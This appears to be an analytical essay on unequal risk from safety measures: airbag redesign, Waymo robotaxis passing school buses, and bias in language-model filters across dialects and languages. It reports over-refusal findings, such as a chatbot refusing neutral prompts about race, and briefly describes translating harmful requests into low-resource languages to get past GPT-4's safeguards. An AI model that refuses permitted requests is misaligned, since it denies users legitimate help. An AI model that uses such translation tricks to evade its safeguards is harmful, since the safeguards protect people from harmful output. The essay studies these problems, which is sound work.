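The final estimates were slightly less lopsided. NHTSA now projected 140 child deaths without a change, and expected weaker airbags to prevent 47 of them. It also expected weaker airbags to spare most of the 25 drivers whom airbags might otherwise kill, and four to 22 belted adult passengers. But it estimated that they would fail to save 34 to 280 adult and teenage passengers and 16 to 151 drivers whom the existing airbags would have saved. The agency acknowledged that its decision depended less on these calculations than on the need to quickly stop airbags from killing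 people.

The Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings, which had campaigned about the danger to children, was among the strongest opponents. It argued that a modest reduction in child deaths did not justify the extra adult deaths. It preferred on-off switches and airbags that did not inflate in slow crashes, which would protect children without reducing protection for adults. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that manufacturers were escaping a test they could already pass with better designs.

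These are good objections because they challenge the assumption that some people had to be put at greater risk. NHTSA agreed that better designs were possible and already legal, but thought they would take longer to reach the whole fleet. It therefore made the change temporary, until September 2001, and later extended the deadline to 2006.

NHTSA had concluded that the 1991 law prevented it from abolishing the unbelted test, so it let carmakers replace the barrier crash with a test in which a sled carries the car and slows it from 30 miles per hour more gradually. The carmakers' first version was so mild that unbelted dummies in a 1993 Taurus met the existing injury limits without a working airbag. The agency adopted a harsher version and added limits on neck injury.

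### What happened after the redesign

Manufacturers quickly adopted the sled test, using it to certify about 99% of new vehicles by the start of the 1999 model year. Most new vehicles had weaker airbags by then. On average, peak pressure had fallen by 13%, and pressure rose more slowly.

Kahane compared child deaths from airbags in low- and moderate-speed crashes between 1998 and 2003. For every billion years of vehicle registration, there were 353 such deaths in vehicles with the older airbags and 62 in vehicles certified with the sled test. That is a fall of 83%, compared with the 44% the agency had hoped for. Children's risk of dying in a frontal crash from any cause was 45% lower with the newer airbags. Driver deaths caused by airbags fell by 70%.

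Families had also changed where children sat. In vehicles that still had the original airbags, the rate of child deaths from airbags fell from 887 per billion vehicle-years in 1990–1997 to 353 in 1998–2003. The airbags in these vehicles had not changed, so Kahane attributes the 60% drop to changes in behaviour, mainly moving children to the back seat. Together, the new airbags and the changes in behaviour cut the rate by 93%.

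A national campaign had urged parents to make that move. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a review from 2010, cites surveys in which the share of parents who thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. Crash records from Florida, Maryland and Utah confirm that people acted on the advice, at least for younger children:

| Age of child | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 |
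|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 to 7 | 33% | 19% |
| 8 to 12 | 39% | 35% |

This part of the remedy made parents responsible for a danger that engineers had built into the car. It worked less well where drivers had to pay attention on every trip. Many pickup trucks have no back seat, so manufacturers fitted them with a switch to turn off the passenger airbag. A survey in 2000 found that drivers had left the airbag on for 26% of passengers aged one to six and 41% of those aged seven or eight.

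NHTSA counted more than 290 deaths from frontal airbags in minor or moderate crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. It could confirm only one such death in 2008.

The effect on the adults whom the agency had expected to be worse off is harder to assess. Kahane found no significant change in the overall risk of death in frontal crashes for drivers or for passengers aged 13 and over. His best estimate was no change for drivers and a 5% reduction for passengers. Unbelted passengers, who were expected to lose the most, appeared to do slightly better than before, although that result could easily be due to chance.

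This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the feared trade-off. The 95% confidence interval for drivers runs from a 5% fall in risk to a 4% rise, which includes the agency's forecast of a 0.3% to 2.8% rise for adults sitting in the normal position. An 83% reduction in the 140 projected child deaths would save about 116 children. Around 13,400 drivers died in frontal crashes in 1994, so a rise of roughly 1% in drivers' risk, too small to detect in Kahane's data, would cancel out that gain.

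Some unbelted drivers may have lost protection, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In direct head-on impacts, their risk of death was 10% higher with the newer airbags, and 22% higher if they were in passenger cars. Both results are statistically significant, but Kahane tested dozens of subgroups, and some would probably have reached significance by chance. When he looked only at models whose airbags manufacturers had definitely made less forceful, the 10% rise shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the rise in passenger cars grew to 30%.

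Even if the 10% figure is right, these drivers were still better off than they would have been with no airbag. The original airbags had cut unbelted drivers' risk in such crashes by 34%, and a 10% rise from there would leave a reduction of about 27%. Kahane urges these drivers to buckle up.

Unbelted drivers no taller than 5 feet 3 inches, whom the redesign was supposed to help, had a 33% higher risk of death in head-on impacts with the newer airbags. They were less likely to be killed by the airbag itself, but such deaths had always been only about 1% of frontal-crash deaths among women of that height. A modest loss of protection in severe crashes could therefore outweigh the entire gain in minor ones. Kahane suggests that short drivers might be punching through the lower part of a weaker airbag, or reaching the steering wheel before the airbag has filled.

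### Female dummies

Problems of this kind are easy to miss when every adult dummy in the official test is the size of an average man. The 1997 sled test still used that dummy, although the new rule was meant to protect children and short drivers.

In September 1996 Anita Glass Lindsey petitioned NHTSA to test seat belts and airbags with a dummy representing a small woman. Just over a week earlier, the carmakers' association had recommended using one in tests simulating drivers very close to the wheel. NHTSA granted Lindsey's petition in January 1997, which committed it only to considering the idea. A suitable dummy already existed, and the agency's researchers had been using it that year to study drivers who sat too close. But a manufacturer could still certify a car without finding out what its airbag would do to a small woman.

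NHTSA set the requirement in May 2000, in another rule with the same title, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*. The rule called for airbags that posed less risk, particularly to small women and young children, and added several new dummies to test them. It also brought back the barrier crash test with unbelted dummies, now at up to 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers phased in the new airbags between September 2003 and September 2006, and the last deadline fell exactly ten years after Lindsey's petition. Many of these airbags use sensors in the seat to estimate the passenger's size or weight, then switch off for a child or inflate gently.

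The rules raised the top speed of the belted test from 30 to 35 miles per hour for the dummy representing an average man, starting with 2008 models. When Kahane wrote in August 2006, the same increase for the small female dummy was still only a proposal.

The female dummy is also very small. It represents the 5th percentile, so about 95% of women are bigger. Testing with both this dummy and the average male dummy covers a much wider range of bodies than testing with the male dummy alone, but neither has the build of an average woman, so an airbag that suits both won't necessarily suit an average woman.

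In November 2025 the Department of Transportation unveiled the design of THOR-05F, a more advanced dummy of a small woman, based on female anatomy rather than a scaled-down man. No one has to test with it until NHTSA writes it into its official tests.

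## Automated vehicles: fewer injuries overall and new risks for some road users

Airbags raised the risk for young children in the front seat. Crash figures for automated vehicles show no comparable effect so far. They suggest that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all safer around these vehicles than around human drivers, but they don't separate children from adults, and they omit dangers that don't end in a crash.

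### The case for deploying early

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers, delaying them means more deaths, and some supporters conclude that we have a moral duty to deploy them quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled two policies: introducing vehicles only marginally safer than human drivers, or waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early deployment prevented more harm. This makes sense if vehicles already on the road also receive the later improvements, because waiting then gains very little, and people die in the meantime who could have been saved. The argument would be weaker if an early disaster turned the public against the technology, as NHTSA once feared would happen with airbags.

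Waymo's vehicles seem to be much safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how human drivers would have done over the same distance using police crash records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

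| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

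(The approximate counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.)

Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, thinks it unfair to compare a brand-new robotaxi full of safety features with human-driven traffic that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo can partly answer this objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which compared its robotaxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for the robotaxis. The main benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and makes no adjustment for time of day. It is a reasonable baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

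Deaths are much harder to assess. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so 40,000 deaths a year is roughly one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. One or two more or fewer fatal crashes would greatly change the comparison, and the national rate is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable result on deaths, so it counts them with serious injuries. It points instead to a simulation based on reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a simulation of past human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only automated vehicles would cause.

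### Concentrated risks

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, accepts that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but he thinks this standard is not enough. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding robotaxis that have just run a red light. Although he doesn't expect anything like this to happen, he argues that very few people would call those vehicles acceptably safe, even with 30,000 fewer deaths.

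In his other, less extreme example, wealthy passengers ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean about 22,600 deaths, still far below 40,000. Pedestrians who couldn't afford a robotaxi would face more danger so that wealthy passengers could be safer.

Much of Koopman's case is about what the public will accept, and he predicts that headlines about dead schoolchildren would overshadow any talk of lives saved. He is probably right, but an unpopular policy isn't necessarily wrong. His question about the wealthy passengers, "better for whom?", matters more here. He wants a requirement on average risk and also a ban on any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users.

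Waymo's pedestrian figures show the opposite of Koopman's second scenario, and they are also relevant to the first, even without a breakdown by age. Waymo's vehicles had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. Even if all seven involved children, children would be worse off only if they made up less than about 7.5% of those 93. A large hidden increase in injuries to child pedestrians therefore looks unlikely at the current scale, though seven crashes are too few to tell whether the result for a small group was due to chance.

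Crash figures don't cover Koopman's other examples, such as a robotaxi that parks across a fire station's driveway or drives into a police operation. Waymo counts the collision if another car hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but nobody records a crash when a robotaxi delays a fire engine. The people harmed by that delay may be at home rather than on the road.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles in Austin and Atlanta began driving past school buses that were showing these signals.

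Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this caused no such problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car would then stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive off while the stop arm was still out. The software prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped, which increased the risk to children getting on and off the bus.

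Waymo identified the fault in October and updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

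School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, and then recorded two or three more violations. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was loading, four of them before the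 Waymo car moved.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Cameras on the Austin district's 519 buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000. Waymo's 24 passes therefore account for a tiny fraction of the danger to the district's pupils, but its vehicles also make up very little of the traffic. A fair comparison would require data on how often human drivers and Waymo vehicles each encounter a stopped bus, which these totals don't include.

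No Waymo car had struck a child in Austin when The Texas Tribune (2026) covered the dispute in March. In January, however, a Waymo car had hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. That crash led to a separate federal investigation.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. When a district police official said that children were less safe with a Waymo passing their bus, the company replied that its vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. It also said its performance around buses had improved. The pedestrian figure, which may well be accurate, averages over all pedestrians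 on all streets, while the official was talking about children beside a stopped bus.

Waymo had a respectable reason to refuse the pause, though it may not have been the company's actual reason. If people had taken ordinary taxis or driven themselves during those hours, human drivers would have covered more miles and, according to Waymo's figures, injured more people. The pause would have protected a small group from a specific hazard while adding some risk for everyone else on the road. A narrower measure, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops at those times, might have avoided most of that added risk.

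In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The investigation, which remains open, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is a good sign, though the period includes the summer holidays.

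The episode supports another of Koopman's warnings, that a good record doesn't guarantee the next software update will be safe. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before the August release. None of the passes that prompted the recall led to a collision, so they didn't show up in Waymo's crash rates.

### Detecting children and people with darker skin

A vehicle can also put some pedestrians at greater risk by detecting them less reliably than others. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern reported in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that standard image-recognition models were somewhat worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Xinyue Li and colleagues later ran a larger test, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, of eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images, with people's apparent age, gender and skin tone labelled by hand. The proportion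 of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. An early draft also highlighted a smaller gap by skin tone, but the later version emphasised age.

These tests ran research models on single camera images. A Waymo vehicle combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and it observes a pedestrian over many moments. It may therefore easily detect a person on the road whom a model would miss in one photograph. The results don't give an error rate for any robotaxi in service.

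I expect the extra sensors to reduce differences in detection by skin tone more than differences by age. Lidar and radar respond to a body's shape and distance, and don't depend on visible contrast between skin and background. But children are smaller targets for every sensor and are more easily hidden behind parked cars. Companies could settle this by publishing the complete system's detection rates by age, including how far away it first detects each person.

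### How a planner shares out risk

After the vehicle detects everyone nearby, its trajectory planner determines how much room to give each of them. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts how other road users will move, and scores each path. The vehicle follows the path with the best score and then repeats the process. Since nearly every path puts somebody at a little risk, the scoring function determines how the vehicle distributes that risk.

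In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp tried to make this distribution explicit. Their planner estimates the risk to each road user, then combines five principles: lowering the total risk, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst-off, taking account of who is responsible for the danger, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. They tested the algorithm on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

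A simplified cost function with only the first three principles looks like this:

$$J = w_T\,(r_1 + \dots + r_n) + w_E\,D + w_M\,\max(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Here $r_i$ is the risk to person $i$, and $D$ is the sum of the differences in risk between every pair of people. The weights $w_T$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much the total, equality and the highest individual risk each count.

Suppose a robotaxi is overtaking a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. It can pass close to the cyclist or move over towards the oncoming car. The risks below are invented, in chances per hundred million:

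| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | $D$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Move over | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

A planner that minimizes only total risk passes close to the cyclist. If we set $w_T$ to 1 and add only the equality term, passing close has a cost of $8 + 10w_E$ and moving over has a cost of 9, so the vehicle moves over once $w_E$ exceeds 0.1. If we add only the worst-off term instead, the costs are $8 + 6w_M$ and $9 + 3w_M$, and the vehicle moves over once $w_M$ exceeds one third. Facts about the road don't determine these weights, so whoever sets them is deciding how much extra total risk is worth accepting to protect the cyclist.

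The equality term would be dangerous by itself. A path that gave all three people a risk of 5 would also have a $D$ of zero, although it is worse for everyone than moving over. The other two terms prevent the planner from choosing it.

The vehicle usually has a third option, which is to slow down and wait behind the cyclist. This might reduce everyone's risk to almost nothing and delay the passenger by ten seconds. Real planning software also has to balance progress against safety, and the school-bus fault came from such a trade-off. An example with only two options, both of which endanger someone, can make a conflict look harder to avoid than it is.

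Some governments restrict these choices. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, but that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It also ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. A 2021 German law similarly bans weighing human lives by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also prohibit a vehicle from putting the safety of the people inside it above the safety of those outside.

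The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The first aim is more demanding than matching the average driver, but neither aim covers how the remaining risk should be divided between passengers and everyone else.

The German and EU provisions would rule out a car that swerved into pedestrians to save its passenger. They protect the cyclist much less, because a lane position that raises someone's risk by a few in a hundred million doesn't look like sacrificing anyone. But over millions of overtakings, such small choices could affect more people than emergency swerves do.

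### One trip or a whole fleet

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf an automated vehicle makes its choices. It could be acting for its user, in place of a human driver, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of vehicles will behave. She calls this the moral proxy problem and shows that the answer can change what the car ought to do.

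In her example, a self-driving car in Britain approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. The passenger is safe either way. Expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes.

A car that minimises expected deaths will change lanes. But Thoma thinks many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. She considers this neither irrational nor immoral. If the car acts for an individual driver, it should arguably be able to make the same risk-averse choice.

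Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for 100,000 independent cases of the same kind. Staying in lane leads to 300 expected deaths. Changing lanes leads to 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. To the designer, always staying in lane looks like refusing to save about 100 people. Thoma points out that nobody used to be in this position, because no one controlled the decisions of thousands of human drivers.

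Thoma deliberately sets aside how risk is distributed, but in her example the distribution favors changing lanes. Staying in lane puts a 0.3% risk on the person at the roadside, while changing lanes puts a 0.1% risk on each of the two people in the other car. Changing lanes therefore lowers the highest individual risk as well as the total, so someone who wants to protect the worst-off should agree with the designer. The only reason left to stay in lane is an aversion to two deaths at once, and Keeney found that this catastrophe aversion conflicts with equal risks.

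Both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. Letting each user choose a setting would respect reasonable disagreement about risk and spare passengers risks they would have refused, but it would almost certainly kill more people overall. If the settings covered the passenger's own safety, everyone might also choose to put themselves first, even though they would all prefer that nobody did. A single rule for the fleet avoids these problems but gives a company or government control over choices that individuals used to make.

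I think the fleet's perspective is the better one for robotaxis. Waymo owns the cars it recalled, its passengers have no control over the software, and an empty car on its way to a pickup has no user to represent. A passenger's willingness to take risks is also a poor reason to put a cyclist at greater risk.

But the fleet-level argument depends on the cases being independent, so that good and bad luck even out over 100,000 of them. Software errors don't even out, because the same error can affect every vehicle running that software. The August 2025 release put the same fault into thousands of Waymo vehicles, and each could make the same mistake at a stopped bus.

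## Language-model safeguards: who bears their errors

A robotaxi has to detect a pedestrian before it can avoid one, and research models detect some pedestrians less reliably than others. The safeguards on language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They have to recognise a harmful request or answer before they can block it, and they work better on some people's language than on others'.

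A language-model safeguard can block harmless text, which is a false positive, or let harmful text through, which is a miss. Developers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false positives, but the people whose text gets blocked may gain little from the extra protection.

### From prompts to a safety score

To give a model a safety score, evaluators send it a set of prompts and collect its answers. A grader, usually another model, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. A threshold $t$ turns the scores into verdicts, and the average of the verdicts is the safety total:

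$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers with a score of } t \text{ or more}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

As in any such average, a dialect that makes up 1% of the prompts can change the result by at most one percentage point.

Many companies also run a filter alongside the model, which scores each message in the same way and blocks those that reach the threshold. Suppose a filter screens 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. A tenth of each come from speakers of a dialect that resembles text the filter learned to flag, and the resemblance adds 0.2 to the score of everything they write. The results might look like this:

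| Threshold | Harmful missed, dialect (of 10) | Harmful missed, others (of 90) | Harmless blocked, dialect (of 100) | Harmless blocked, others (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 36 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 20 | 54 |

Lowering the threshold cuts missed harms from 38 to 19 but blocks 50 more harmless messages. The lower threshold blocks a fifth of dialect speakers' harmless messages, compared with 6% of everyone else's.

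The threshold is the same for everybody only on paper. If the dialect adds $b$ to a message's score $s$, then

$$s + b \ge t \quad \text{is the same condition as} \quad s \ge t - b$$

With $b = 0.2$, dialect speakers already faced an effective threshold of 0.5 when everyone else's was 0.7. The shift has some benefit, because the filter also misses a smaller share of harmful messages in the dialect. A developer who could identify the dialect reliably could cancel the shift by raising the threshold for messages in the dialect.

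No threshold will help if the filter can't tell harmful from harmless text in a language. Researchers measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### How toxicity filters learned to penalise a dialect

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that the people labelling tweets to train hate-speech classifiers had tended to mark African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with other tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that labellers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to find it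 offensive. Part of the error therefore came from the labels, and a classifier that fit the labels better would have reproduced more of that error.

Other kinds of speech besides dialect have also triggered errors. Sabadin and colleagues recount that in 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a widely used toxicity scorer on the tweets of prominent American drag queens, and it rated a considerable number of the drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. Dias Oliva and her co-authors blamed "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that members of a group exchange partly to cope with hostility from outside it.

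These errors then spread from filters to language models. Developers had begun to "detoxify" the models by training them on text that a classifier labeled clean, or by steering them away from words it rated as toxic. Albert Xu and colleagues tested several such methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). The detoxified models produced less toxic text on average but became worse at predicting text in general, and the loss was greater for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups.

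### Recent tests in English

Unnecessary refusals have become less common in several families of chatbots. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models that had been given a user's demographic profile. Alibaba's largest early Qwen model wrongly refused 17% of the time on a task about judging offensiveness, while the next generation did so about 2% of the time. Meta's Llama models also improved substantially, but Google's Gemma models got worse between their first and second generations.

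Naming a group can still trigger a refusal. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language. Swahili speakers were better off on this test. But it used only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether they also get less protection from harmful ones.

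Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They gave two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user gave no identity but made the request in African American or Singaporean English.

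Announcing a Black identity increased refusals. Writing in dialect reduced them almost to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text. They were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Dialect speakers therefore got more information with less filtering, which could be good or bad for them depending on the question. (The dialect appeared only in a short instruction that the researchers wrote with a model's help, and the African American version began with "Yo", so real users might get different results.)

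Filters for image generators show that dialect can push errors in either direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. The results for two of the filters they tested were:

| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T, an open-source filter | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's moderation service |
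|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked far more harmless requests in African American and Chicano English. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless requests in any variety, but caught slightly fewer harmful ones in most dialects.

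Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling explained these results by adding random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed the false positive rate of NSFW-T, the open-source filter, by less than half a point, which rules out spelling as the explanation there. Spelling may explain more of the result for OpenAI's service, where typos matched to Jamaican English cut the detection rate by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point fall for the dialect itself.

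No native speakers checked the translations, and some changed more than grammar. A skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the word "sick" could raise a toxicity score by itself. By one automatic measure, the similarity between harmless requests in Chicano English and their originals was 0.61, only slightly higher than the 0.56 between two different requests from the same category. Translating everything back into standard English showed almost no change in meaning or toxicity, so the penalty is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

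When Kim and colleagues trained a filter of the same type only on standard English, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points with no loss of accuracy. This was an easier test than real speech, because the training and test examples came from the same translation process and the filters got nearly everything right. But the result suggests that developers could remove much of the difference without exposing anyone else to more harm.

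### Gaps between languages

Safeguards used to fail much more often outside English. In 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English.

When OpenAI updated its moderation service in September 2024, it reported a 42% improvement on an internal test covering 40 languages, with the largest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. Refusals of ordinary medical questions have also nearly disappeared. In *HealMed* (2026), the older GPT-4o refused 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. Across nine languages, it refused 0.44%, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two refusals in 3,600 answers.

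Detecting hateful text remains much harder in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters in eleven languages on cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Two of the filters were a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard:

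| Language | Harmless flagged, small → large | Hateful missed, small → large | AUC, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% → 26% | 15% → 9% | 0.73 → 0.84 |
| Polish | 44% → 31% | 42% → 19% | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| Arabic | 43% → 29% | 50% → 63% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 23% → 20% | 72% → 77% | 0.54 → 0.54 |

The large model made fewer errors of both kinds in English and Polish. In Arabic it flagged less harmless text but missed more hate, which is roughly the effect of raising the threshold for flagging text. Average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 across the other nine languages but hardly changed in Arabic and Hindi. An average over all eleven would show clear progress and hide the widening gap between these two languages and the rest. Individual native speakers could classify the texts well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless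 cases) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

Reporting only false positives can make the worst-served group look the best treated. One of the five filters was a list of offensive words. Its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script, but the Hindi test messages were in Latin script, so it flagged none of the harmless messages and missed all of the hateful ones.

Sabadin and colleagues also say that another filter, PolyGuard, misses hateful content and flags harmless content most often in Arabic. It missed 16% of hateful Arabic cases, against less than 6% in every other language except Hindi, so the lack of protection is clear. The claim about false positives is weaker, because PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless cases in Arabic and 57% to 65% in the other languages, and a spread that large could easily arise by chance.

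Comparing the best and worst of many groups generally exaggerates the differences between them. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and evaluators tested 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. With 400 cases per language, the average gap would be 4.6 points.

Sabadin and colleagues all work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing filters depend too much on wording, but they published their data and code. The Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard models were designed to screen requests to chatbots under broad safety rules, so a test of subtle hate speech probably makes them look worse than they are at their usual job. But none of the eleven languages is truly short of training data, and speakers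 of smaller languages may fare worse.

### The same advice for different people

Even a safeguard that handles everyone's language equally well can allow advice that is safe for most users but dangerous for others. A suggestion to save money by skipping restaurant meals is harmless to most people but might be risky for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They drew on Reddit discussions to write questions about health and money that anybody might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

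Another OpenAI model, o3, then graded each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in front of it. The answers themselves were the same both times:

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | about 5 |
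| High | 5 | 3 |

The generic user has the same function as the average-sized male dummy in a crash test. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". If 90% of users had low vulnerability and an average score of 5.5, and the other 10% were highly vulnerable with an average score of 3, the overall average would be 5.25 and the model would pass as safe.

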